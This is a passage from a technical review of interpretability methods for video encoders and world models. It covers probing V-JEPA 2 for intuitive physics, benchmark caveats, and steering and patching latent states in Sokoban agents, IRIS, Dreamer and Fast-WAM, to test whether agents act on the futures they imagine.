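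Detecting shuffled frames showed a similar jump, but counting objects and classifying still images did not, so depth alone does not explain the jump. Joseph and colleagues also blocked attention between nearby patches and moments, only in the zone's layers. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on possible and impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy on still images hardly changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. These results are stronger evidence than a probe score alone because they show that identifying direction and judging whether a video is possible depend on the same local comparisons.

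### The case against a built-in physics engine

A physics engine, the part of a video game that moves objects, stores a few variables for each object, such as position and velocity, and uses them for every calculation. Some cognitive scientists think that people have something similar in their heads. Joseph and colleagues asked whether V-JEPA 2 has one, and found that the evidence went against it on five counts:

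| With a physics engine inside | Finding |
|---|---|
| Acceleration is worked out from velocity | Both become readable at the same stage |
| Velocity has a horizontal and a vertical part | Speed and direction describe the encoding better |
| Different tasks share the same variables | Direction and plausibility occupy separate subspaces |
| Each variable takes up few dimensions | Direction takes up dozens |
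| Each object's motion has its own place | Direction is spread across many patches |

The third row is based on a comparison of subspaces, the sets of directions in the latent space that the probes use. In a $d$-dimensional latent space, a random $k$-dimensional subspace captures on average a share $k/d$ of any other subspace. In layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2, the subspace for the ball's direction had 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 13.3%. Its measured overlap with the subspace for plausibility was 12.9%. The two are nearly orthogonal, so changing one would barely affect the other.

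For the fourth row, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, removed everything it used from the latents, and trained another on what was left:

$$X^{(k+1)} = X^{(k)} - X^{(k)} Q_k Q_k^\top ,$$

where $X^{(k)}$ holds the latents in round $k$ and $Q_k$ the dimensions used by that round's probe. They repeated this until the probes failed. They then tried to steer the latents of test videos so that every ball appeared to move at 90°. A separate probe, trained on other data, measured the result. Before steering, its readings were on average 82.9° from the target. Steering with one to five of the earlier probes left an error of more than 50°, and it took 20 probes, or 40 dimensions, to reduce it to 11.9°. In language models, by contrast, changing a single direction is often enough to alter a behaviour.

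These results make it unlikely that V-JEPA 2 has a single component that encodes direction, but they do not rule out a physics engine as firmly as Joseph and colleagues suggest. A physics engine could use velocity to compute whether a movement is possible and store the result in a different subspace. The two subspaces would then be separate even though one variable was computed from the other. Needing 40 dimensions could also mean that the encoder stores many copies of the same value. The steering was evaluated with a probe, which does not show whether V-JEPA 2's predictor would have predicted a different path for the ball.

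### Rankings that depend on the probe

If joint-embedding training gives models a better grasp of physics, they should outperform others whichever method is used to read their features. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared three kinds of training: predicting features (V-JEPA), filling in pixels (VideoMAE) and generating video by diffusion (LTX-Video). They read the features with linear probes, with small neural networks, and with attentive probes, which take in the whole sequence of features and can compare moments in time.

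For IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones, which happens by chance in one scene out of six. The second benchmark, MVP, pairs similar videos that need opposite answers, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
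|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

The ranking of video models can depend on the type of probe. On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE ranks last with a linear probe and first with an attentive one. On MVP, the same switch moves LTX-Video from first to last. The order at the top of IntPhys 2 is uncertain, because the test set has only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's attentive score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. Two studies that both used linear probes on IntPhys 2 also disagree. Hristov and colleagues found V-JEPA 2 ahead of VideoMAEv2 (57.9% vs. 49.2% of clips), while Punzo and colleagues, who used different data splits and scoring,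 found the reverse.

The MVP results also show how much a trained probe can add. Nearly all of the MVP pairs that Punzo and colleagues used come from GRASP and InfLevel, where V-JEPA's prediction error had identified the impossible video only 66% of the time on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. An attentive probe on V-JEPA's features got 95% of pairs right under a stricter rule. The improvement is probably partly because the features contain much more about physics than the prediction error reveals, and partly because the probe learned patterns specific to these benchmarks from thousands of labelled examples.

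Punzo and colleagues agree with Joseph and colleagues that early layers are the least informative, but they don't always find a decline towards the output. On MVP, a small neural network reading V-JEPA 2's layers scored 52% a quarter of the way through the model and 86% at the last layer. The jump one-third of the way through is well supported for IntPhys, but the best layer for reading physics depends on the task.

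### Why clean scenes cannot rank models

Like the rolling-ball videos, many physics tests show one object on an empty background with a fixed camera. *CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tests whether such scenes can distinguish good models from bad ones. In its simulation, a puck hits a box of unknown mass and friction. The model sees two videos of hits at known speeds, including how far the box slides, and a third that stops at contact. A linear readout on the model's frozen features must then predict how far the box slides in the third.

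The physics is simple in the ideal case. The box leaves the collision at a speed proportional to the puck's speed $v$, and friction stops it after a distance proportional to $v^2$. One earlier slide $d_1$ is therefore enough to predict the new one:

$$\log d_3 = \log d_1 + 2\log\frac{v_3}{v_1}.$$

If a box slides 9 cm when hit at 0.45 m/s, it should slide 16 cm when hit at 0.60 m/s. Mass and friction affect the distance, but this prediction doesn't require knowing either one separately.

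Mehta and Baviskar compared eight ways of representing the videos over 2,000 episodes. These are the $R^2$ values for the third slide:

| Representation | Fixed camera, empty table | Varied camera, lighting and clutter |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Differences between frames | 0.996 | 0.944 |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 |
| VC-1 (image encoder for robots) | 0.985 | 0.712 |
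| R3M (image encoder for robots) | 0.990 | 0.703 |
| DINOv2 (general image encoder) | 0.980 | 0.673 |
| Untrained network | 0.977 | 0.476 |
| Puck's speed alone | 0.524 | 0.514 |

In the clean scene, an untrained network does almost as well as V-JEPA 2, and raw pixels do just as well. With a fixed camera, the distance the box slides is also a distance across the image, which a linear readout can recover from almost any features. Replacing the first two videos with those of a different box removed the whole gain in both scenes. This confirms that the readouts used the earlier slides, but not that the encoder processed them in a sophisticated way.

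V-JEPA 2 performs best in the varied scene. When Mehta and Baviskar used the readouts to choose a push that would send the box a given distance, the typical miss was 4.0 mm with V-JEPA 2 and 19.6 mm with the untrained network, which was about the same as ignoring the box. This is the best evidence here that V-JEPA 2's training helps with physical prediction, though simple differences between frames did almost as well, possibly because the camera changes were small.

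CALIPER also gives a reason for caution about the finding that direction takes dozens of dimensions. When Mehta and Baviskar erased the dimensions that a probe used to read mass from raw pixels, the probe's $R^2$ in the clean scene fell by only 0.001. Pixels record the box's position in every frame, so the same information was available in other dimensions. In the varied scene, the same erasure lowered $R^2$ by 0.350. The rolling-ball videos were similarly clean, so part of the redundancy that Joseph and colleagues found may come from the scene rather than from V-JEPA 2.

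### Whether video alone is enough

Infants show some grasp of permanence and continuity before their first birthday, but V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52% on IntPhys 2. To test whether the kind of video was the problem, Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50%. A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%, and a VideoMAE trained on SAYCam scored 53%. Neither more video nor video from a child's viewpoint seemed to help, and Su and colleagues argue that visual data alone may not be enough. Children also move, reach and push, and can connect these actions with what they see.

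The experiment is weaker than the argument. As Su and colleagues acknowledge, SAYCam contains far less than a child sees. Its 472 hours equal about 40 days at 12 waking hours a day. All four models scored within four points of each other and close to chance, so the test can't rank their training methods, just as CALIPER's clean scene couldn't. Punzo and colleagues' probes recovered a good deal of information from V-JEPA 2's features on the same benchmark, so the low scores may partly result from using prediction error as the measure. Xu and Cai's model gives the argument some support, because it was trained on a larger collection of children's videos and still ended up only in the mid-50s on IntPhys and near 50% on a second benchmark.

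Actions may well help a model learn physics, but this remains untested because none of the four models received any. Adding actions doesn't turn prediction error into a measure of physics, since colour still affects the error of LeWorldModel, which learns from actions.

### Using these scores to inspect an agent

V-JEPA 2's high score on IntPhys is limited evidence that V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner built on V-JEPA 2, understands that a cup will fall if the gripper lets go of it over the edge of a table. IntPhys doesn't test support. Solidity and collision, which are also very important for a robot that handles objects, are among the principles on which the original V-JEPA did worst.

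The planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, shares V-JEPA 2's encoder, so findings from probes of that encoder also apply to the planner. Surprise scores depend on the predictor, and the planner has its own, so only scores from that predictor are evidence about the planner's forecasts.

A low score is just as hard to interpret, because it doesn't show that the information is missing. V-JEPA 2 scores close to chance on IntPhys 2 when measured by prediction error, yet an attentive probe ranked the clips correctly in 66% of scenes, four times the chance rate.

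A more useful test would copy the falling-ball design. The gripper would open either over the table or beyond its edge, and in each place the cup would either stay up or fall. The inspector would run all four cases through V-JEPA 2-AC's own predictor, with varied cameras and lighting, and compare the results with those from raw pixels and an untrained network. If the falling cup produced the higher error over the table and the floating cup produced it beyond the edge, the forecasts would depend on whether the cup was supported. To use the error as an alarm, the inspector would also need to set a threshold in advance and count false alarms on new scenes.

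## Does editing a latent state change what the agent predicts or does?

To test whether an agent uses a fact that a probe can read from its latent state, a researcher can edit the state and see what follows:

1. Run the model and record what it predicts or does.
2. Return to the same moment and change the latent state.
3. Run the model forward again with everything else the same, including the random draws.
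4. Compare the two runs.

Any difference between the runs must come from the edit. The simplest kind of edit, called steering, adds a direction to the state:

$$g' = g + \alpha w .$$

Here $g$ is the latent state, $w$ is usually the weight vector of a linear probe, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The probe in the earlier example, $\hat y = 10z_1 + 5z_2 + 20$, has $w = (10, 5)$. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the edit adds $(0.4, 0.2)$ to the state and raises the probe's output by 5 cm. An edit along $w$ always changes the probe's output, so the experiment has to measure something else, such as the next predicted frame or the next action.

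A second kind of edit, patching, copies a state from one run into another. In the terms of *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which swaps states inside transformers, a recipient run continues normally except that a state from a donor run replaces one of its own. If $m$ is the quantity of interest, the recovery rate is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}} .$$

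Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.9 in the donor run, 0.1 in the recipient run and 0.7 after the patch. The recovery is $(0.7 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.75$, so the copied state accounts for most of the difference between the two runs. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of language models that reason in hidden vectors, uses the same scale, with 0 for no improvement and 1 for complete recovery.

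A third kind, ablation, removes a component by setting it to zero or to its average. After any of these edits, the researcher can run a rollout in the world model to see whether the effect lasts.

*Position* argues that if an edit changes behaviour, researchers can conclude only that editing this part of the model has that effect under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the model has no other mechanism for the same behaviour, or that the edit will work on new inputs.

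### A Sokoban agent with no world model

Some of the best evidence that an edit can change an agent's choices comes from a Sokoban-playing agent with no built-in world model. In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game over 250 million moves by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that its training never required it to predict the board. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps 32 numbers per layer for every square of the grid.

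Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in this game would represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each. They labelled each square from what happened in the rest of the episode. A linear probe given only one square's 32 numbers predicted both directions far better than a probe given the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares barely helped, so each square's part of the plan is located at that square.

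The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the network ran 15 extra passes, and the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did. During training, this extra time began to help the agent solve more levels only once the probes had become accurate.

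To test whether the arrows affected the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They repeated the short-route edit at every step and the long-route edit until the agent had entered the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type.

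| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were surprisingly effective at changing the agent's route, though their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points over five sets. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. The third layer's result for boxes is more convincing, because random edits there almost never produced the long route. In the published examples, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the few edited squares.

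Bush and colleagues describe the process as a parallel, bidirectional search in which the network extends several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaces any that turn out to be blocked. This description rests on examples, so the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it acts on them. They also report signs of planning in a second type of network and in a second game, Mini PacMan, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

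### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network without probes in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, each of which holds one number per square, and found that 59 directly marked future movements, such as "a box on this square will go right".

They tested this classification by ablation. At each step they erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and recomputed its value from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

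Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing along probe directions. Over 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
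| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The first row is the least informative about planning, since those channels feed almost directly into the choice of action. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The probes do worse than the channels because they also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan, which is a general risk of steering with a probe.

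The network's weights explain how it builds a route:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent mark the first few squares of possible routes.
2. Other filters extend each route by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the route, erasing it.
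4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for the last step, two equally good routes both stayed active. Multiplying the route-extending filters by 1.4 let the network solve a level on a 40-by-40 grid, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. They found the same components in four other trained networks.

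The extending filters place activity on the square that a move would lead to, so the network has learned part of a world model without being explicitly trained to. The training reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels don't encode the length of a route. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect first, so an inspector who assumed that it computes its training reward would misunderstand how it compares routes.

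Interventions are also harder to automate than probing. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gave a team of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the main research question, but no internet access. Chung also co-wrote the original study. On average, the team rediscovered 8.33 of the study's 11 findings. It did best on probing, struggled to turn its probes into effective edits, and missed the bidirectional search. The original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, so the score may overstate the agents' ability to make such discoveries.

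### Steering IRIS

Editing a latent state can change a world model's predictions. Zhang used probes to locate the ball and paddle in IRIS's latent states, then shifted those states along the probes' directions in *Breakout*. The KL divergence between the original and edited next-token predictions rose with the strength of the shift, with a correlation of 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these directions.

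The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random direction could give the same figure and Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. KL divergence is zero when there is no shift and can never be negative, so for modest shifts it grows roughly as $c\alpha^2$ in any direction that affects the output. If the strengths $\alpha$ are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is itself about 0.97. The test also shows only that the prediction changed, not that the ball moved in the predicted frame.

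At the largest reported edit strength, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang takes this as a sign that IRIS relies more on the paddle. But edits of equal strength may not move the two objects equal distances on the screen, so the divergence may be larger for the paddle because it moved further.

### One edit, twelve predicted steps

A stricter test is to make one edit and check that the whole predicted future changes as intended. Liu and Chen (2026) do this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their recurrent model has a latent state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding discs from noisy readings of position and velocity. The edit has to produce the future that would follow if one disc suddenly had a different velocity:

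1. Give the model the same history twice, changing one velocity in the latest observation the second time, and subtract the two latent states. Do this for 1,024 cases.
2. Find the $r$ directions that best capture these differences, and put them in a matrix $U_r$.
3. Fit a linear map from the current motion and the requested change to $r$ coefficients, $c$.
4. For a new case, apply $z^* = z + U_r c$ once and let the model predict 12 steps without further observations.

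One or two directions were too few, but four were enough. Liu and Chen then repeated the procedure without changes on three newly trained models. In cases without a collision, 87%, 100% and 71% of the edited rollouts passed every check. In cases where the edit affected a collision, 91%, 92% and 97% passed. The 71% was below the required level, but the preregistered plan required only two of the three models to succeed. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models.

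The same four directions, learned from changes to one velocity component, also worked when both components of a disc's velocity changed together. Liu and Chen could not show that edits to position worked. When they moved a disc by 0.05 to 0.20 units, the edited rollouts passed the accuracy test, but so did rollouts with a random edit or no edit. The shifts were smaller than a disc's radius of 0.25, so the original future was probably close enough to pass.

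The result comes from a very simple world, and the model's training data included the velocity changes that the edits imitate. A model trained only on undisturbed motion might respond less reliably.

### Directions that move

It would be easy to conclude that the model stores velocity in four fixed directions. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed the edit after it entered the state and found that it leaves them almost immediately. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between the edited and unedited states after $k$ steps. For small edits,

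$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0 ,$$

where the matrix $J_k$, the Jacobian, describes how each number in the next state responds to each number in the current one. Suppose a state has two numbers and each step swaps them. An edit of $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$ after one step. Its effect is as strong as before, but someone who monitored only the first number would think it had vanished.

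In the disc model, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the difference (measured by its squared size) remained in the original four directions after one step. When Chen and Liu used the Jacobians to move the four directions, the moved directions contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the difference after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve.

They also tested whether the moved edit still worked by restarting the model partway through a rollout from the unedited state plus the difference the formula predicted. On a scale where 0 is the unedited future and 1 matches the original edit's improvement, nine models scored between 0.74 and 1.03. A second recurrent architecture, an LSTM, gave similar results with six directions.

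The formula is only an approximation for small edits. For full-size edits, a linear estimate made from the unedited state was off by 19% to 116% of the actual change in the predicted future, depending on the model and the type of case.

The original directions could still introduce a new edit up to two steps earlier or later, so they are better understood as a way to introduce an edit than as the place where it is stored. A probe for the edit would need to follow it as it moves. The Sokoban network is easier to steer in this respect because its plan for a square stays at that square and the same vector works at every step.

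### Edits in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in three models that predict images: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which predicts Dreamer-like latents with a transformer. They tested each on a survival game (Crafter), a pole-balancing task (Cartpole) and a platform game (CoinRun). Each model predicted four frames on its own, received one edit while producing the fifth, and then predicted eight more. The unedited rollout used the same actions and random draws.

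The study's reference edit patches in the activation that the model computes from the real frame. Because it requires that frame in advance, it measures how much an edit at that point could achieve. Ten other methods estimated the correction from training examples, including methods based on probe directions and a version of Liu and Chen's method. The table shows gains in accuracy over the unedited rollout, in percentage points.

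| Model and task | Reference patch, edited frame | Reference patch, next eight frames | Best of ten editors, next eight frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
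| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference patch always improved later predictions, so the models do carry corrections forward. The learned editors mostly failed to find those corrections, and the last column overstates their performance because it reports the best of ten, chosen on the test data. A direction that works well for reading a fact often works poorly for changing it. An editor that calculated the change needed to produce a desired probe reading gained 2.06 points on STORM in Crafter and at most 0.21 anywhere else.

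Yao and colleagues traced the failures to two causes by shrinking the reference patch to the size of an editor's change. For one editor, on DIAMOND in Crafter, the shrunken patch also achieved little, so the editor's changes were too small. For another editor, on DreamerV3 in Crafter, the shrunken patch still helped while the editor did harm, so the editor's changes were in the wrong direction. The editors also generalised badly, as 25 of 90 combinations of editor, model and task helped on the validation data but did harm on the test data.

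To find out which part of the state carries an edit forward, Yao and colleagues reset one part to its unedited value one step after the edit. In DIAMOND, resetting the newest frame removed most of the effect. In DreamerV3, resetting the random part $\hat z$ left most of the effect in place, while resetting the memory $h$ removed it. This follows from Dreamer's equations, in which the sequence model uses the edited $\hat z_t$ to compute $h_{t+1}$, so the memory holds the change from then on. In STORM, both the current latent and the stored history carried the edit forward.

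Most of the learned editors are trained to correct the current frame. Training one of them on the next four frames instead improved its results in five of the nine combinations over the following eight frames, and in six of nine over frames 17 to 24. With DIAMOND, the eight-frame gain on Cartpole rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points, but on CoinRun a gain of 0.39 became a loss of 1.17.

### Changing the action or the scene in joint-embedding models

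If a model takes actions as input, a researcher can also change the action and leave the latent state alone. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) audits an action-conditioned JEPA in a two-dimensional simulator of soft objects. The simulator runs the recorded command and an alternative from the same physical state. The audit checks separately whether the object responded, whether the response was visible in the images, and whether the model's prediction changed. The second check matters because a deformation can be too small to alter any pixel, in which case no model could learn its effect from the images.

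Even when the difference was visible, the model's predictions for the two commands differed far less than the encodings of the two real outcomes. Perturbing the state by a matched amount changed the predictions much more than switching the command did. The predictor could therefore respond to a change in the state, but it responded only weakly to actions. Someone comparing this model's rollouts for two commands might wrongly conclude that the choice between them hardly matters.

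A model can also respond strongly to an intervention but in the wrong direction. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared the real and imagined effects of the same interventions on a simulated running robot. In three trained copies of LeWorldModel, the latents contained the relevant quantities, and the encodings of real outcomes showed the interventions' effects. But the effects the models imagined over five steps pointed in the wrong direction and were too large, so they were less accurate than predicting no effect. For example, if the true effect is $(1, 0)$ and the model predicts $(0, 1.5)$, its error is $\sqrt{1 + 2.25} \approx 1.8$, while predicting no effect gives an error of 1.

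A model can predict reward well and still be wrong about the effects it imagines. Vakalis compared TD-MPC2 models of different sizes and found that the agent scored lower when the error in imagined effects was larger, while the error in predicted reward stayed small and nearly constant.

### States the model has never seen

Suppose a model stores a ball's position twice, so that $z_1 = z_2$ in every state it has encountered. An edit that changes only $z_1$ gives the ball two conflicting positions. The model will still make a prediction, but this may reveal more about how the model handles impossible states than about how it uses the ball's position. This is a practical concern for models that store a fact across many dimensions, as V-JEPA 2 appears to do with the direction of motion.

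Patching avoids some of the problem because the donor state is real, but it can still create an unrealistic combination. In the DreamerV3 experiments, the patch paired a new $\hat z$ with the old memory $h$, and the two may never occur together. Setting a component to zero can be just as unnatural, so Taufeeque and colleagues recomputed each erased channel from the current observation.

Another safeguard is to repeat an ablation with different replacements. IRIS represents each frame with 16 tokens, and Zhang tried zeros, an average token and a random token as replacements for each. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same in all three cases, with the token covering the score and some of the bricks first. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of one strange replacement.

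Limiting the size of an edit also helps, but some edits were too weak to work when Yao and colleagues capped their learned editors at the 90th percentile of the corrections in the training data. Staying close to states the model had visited didn't ensure that an edit was correct. One editor moved only along paths between such states, and it still lowered DIAMOND's later accuracy in Cartpole by 2.94 points.

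An inspector can check whether an edit changed anything besides its target. If an edit to a ball's position also changes the score and the paddle, a change in the agent's action is poor evidence that the agent uses the ball's position. Liu and Chen included such checks in their pass criteria.

### Changing a prediction and changing a choice

The disc and *RolloutFaith* experiments fixed the actions in advance, so they could show only that an edit changed a prediction. Whether an edit would also change the agent's choice depends on how the agent uses its predictions. Suppose a planner picks the plan with the smallest predicted distance to the goal, and the predicted distances are 5 for plan A and 9 for plan B. An edit that raises A's distance to 7 changes the imagined future but not the action. An edit that adds 10 to both distances changes both futures drastically, and the planner still picks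 A. An unchanged action is therefore weak evidence that the planner ignored the edited fact.

A trained Dreamer agent's actor takes the latent state as direct input, so an edit to that state can change the action without any rollout. That would show that the policy uses the edited information, but not that it relies on a predicted future. Edits to the Sokoban agent can't separate the two either, because the numbers that encode where a box will go also determine where the agent pushes it.

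In agents that plan with a separate predictor, researchers can run a cleaner test by editing only the predicted states and leaving the current state intact. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) sets up two kinds of edit for LeWorldModel and other planners. One perturbs the encoded current and goal states before the planner compares any plans, so every plan starts from the same altered state. The other perturbs each predicted state just before the model uses it for the next step. If the second kind changes the chosen action, the change must come from the imagined futures, since the agent's information about the present is the same. The same reasoning applies to corrupting the video that a robot policy predicts before it moves.

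## Does an agent act on the future it imagines?

Suppose a robot knocks over a cup, and an inspector finds an imagined rollout in which the cup falls. The rollout may have led the robot to make that movement, or it may only have predicted it. To tell which, the inspector has to know whether the robot would have moved differently if it had imagined something else. A standard Dreamer agent would not have, while a decision-time planner often would. For world action models, it depends on the design.

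### Dreamer's rollouts are forecasts

A trained Dreamer agent chooses each action from its current latent state, without using a rollout. A rollout that an inspector generates from that state is a forecast of the agent's behaviour. The forecast may be accurate because it uses the agent's own actor, but the rollout can't have caused the action.

Rollouts imagined during training help cause a Dreamer agent's actions. If the agent stays away from a ledge, thousands of imagined falls may have made its actor less likely to step off. A new rollout can show that the world model still predicts a fall there, but it is not a record of the rollouts that trained the actor.

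Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, changed DreamerV3 so that rollouts do affect its actions, without retraining it. Before each action, their version works as follows:

1. It imagines a few rollouts of up to 16 steps from the current state.
2. It measures how uncertain the world model is along them. One measure decodes each predicted state, encodes the resulting picture, and compares the encoder's distribution with the dynamics predictor's.
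3. It adjusts the memory $h_t$ slightly to reduce that uncertainty, and repeats the process.
4. The actor chooses an action from the adjusted state.

By that measure, even the decoder's pictures influence what the agent does. In a simulated 3D navigation task, the average score hardly changed (0.66, compared with 0.68 for the standard agent). But in the 17% of episodes where the standard agent scored below 0.50, the average rose from 0.19 to 0.60. Benfeghoul and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when the standard agent does badly. Part of this improvement is probably a selection effect, because almost any change in behavior would bring an unusually bad episode closer to the average. Scores must also have fallen in other episodes, since the overall average did not rise.

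### A planner with three candidates

A decision-time planner such as LeWorldModel's picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which is the squared distance between its last predicted latent and the encoded goal image $z_g$. Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup onto a mark, and $z_g = (4, 2)$. The planner compares three candidates and carries out the best one, and the camera then records the result. A log of the decision might look like this:

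| Candidate | Predicted final latent | Predicted cost | Chosen | Actual final latent | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: push straight ahead | (3, 2) | 1 | yes | (2, 1) | 5 |
| B: push from the left | (4, 0) | 4 | no | unknown | unknown |
| C: stay still | (0, 2) | 16 | no | unknown | unknown |

The planner chose A because A had the lowest predicted cost. If an experimenter changed A's predicted latent to $(1, 2)$, A's cost would rise to 9 and the planner would choose B, so the imagined future is a cause of the action. Based on the costs in the log, the planner would keep choosing A until A's cost exceeded 4.

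Candidate C, staying still, is a useful baseline because, as *CAG-WAM* (2026) points out, a predicted future can contain changes unrelated to the candidate action. If a conveyor belt were carrying the cup towards the mark, staying still might also have a low cost. Here its cost is 16, so the model predicts that the push lowers the cost by 15 compared with staying still.

The actual cost of 5 shows that the model underestimated the cost of A. It doesn't show that B would have been better, because the model may have been just as wrong about B. The log also omits every plan that the search never sampled, and the inspector needs a decoder or a probe to find out what a cost of 1 means on the table. Other planners may log a different quantity. *World Models* describes planners that score rollouts with a reward predictor and a value function, so their logs would record expected reward instead of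 distance to a goal.

### Fast-WAM

Most world action models don't compare several futures. If a model generates a video $v$ first and then an action $a$, its policy is

$$p(a \mid o, l) = \int p(v \mid o, l)\, p(a \mid o, l, v)\, dv ,$$

where $o$ is the current observation and $l$ is the instruction. The formula gives the action part access to the video, but this part may have learned to ignore it. In that case $p(a \mid o, l, v)$ would be the same for every $v$, and the robot would move in the same way whatever it imagined.

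Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, tested whether robots need the video at all. They built four versions of one policy from the same pretrained video generator:

- Fast-WAM learns to predict both video and actions, but an attention mask prevents the action part from reading future frames. When the robot runs, the model skips the future frames and computes the action from the current one.
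- The joint version generates video and actions together, and each can read the other.
- The video-first version generates the future and then works out the actions.
- The last version is Fast-WAM without any video prediction during training.

They tested these on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and on LIBERO, which has 40 tasks for a single arm.

| Version | Imagines while acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
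|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | no | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | no | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing video prediction from training lowered the RoboTwin score by 8 points, but removing it from the running robot did not lower the score. Results were similar for a real robot folding towels, where the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time and the other three performed comparably to one another. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its actions, compared with 810 for the version that predicts video first. Yuan and colleagues suggest that video prediction helps mainly because it improves what the model learns, rather than because the robot needs to see ahead.

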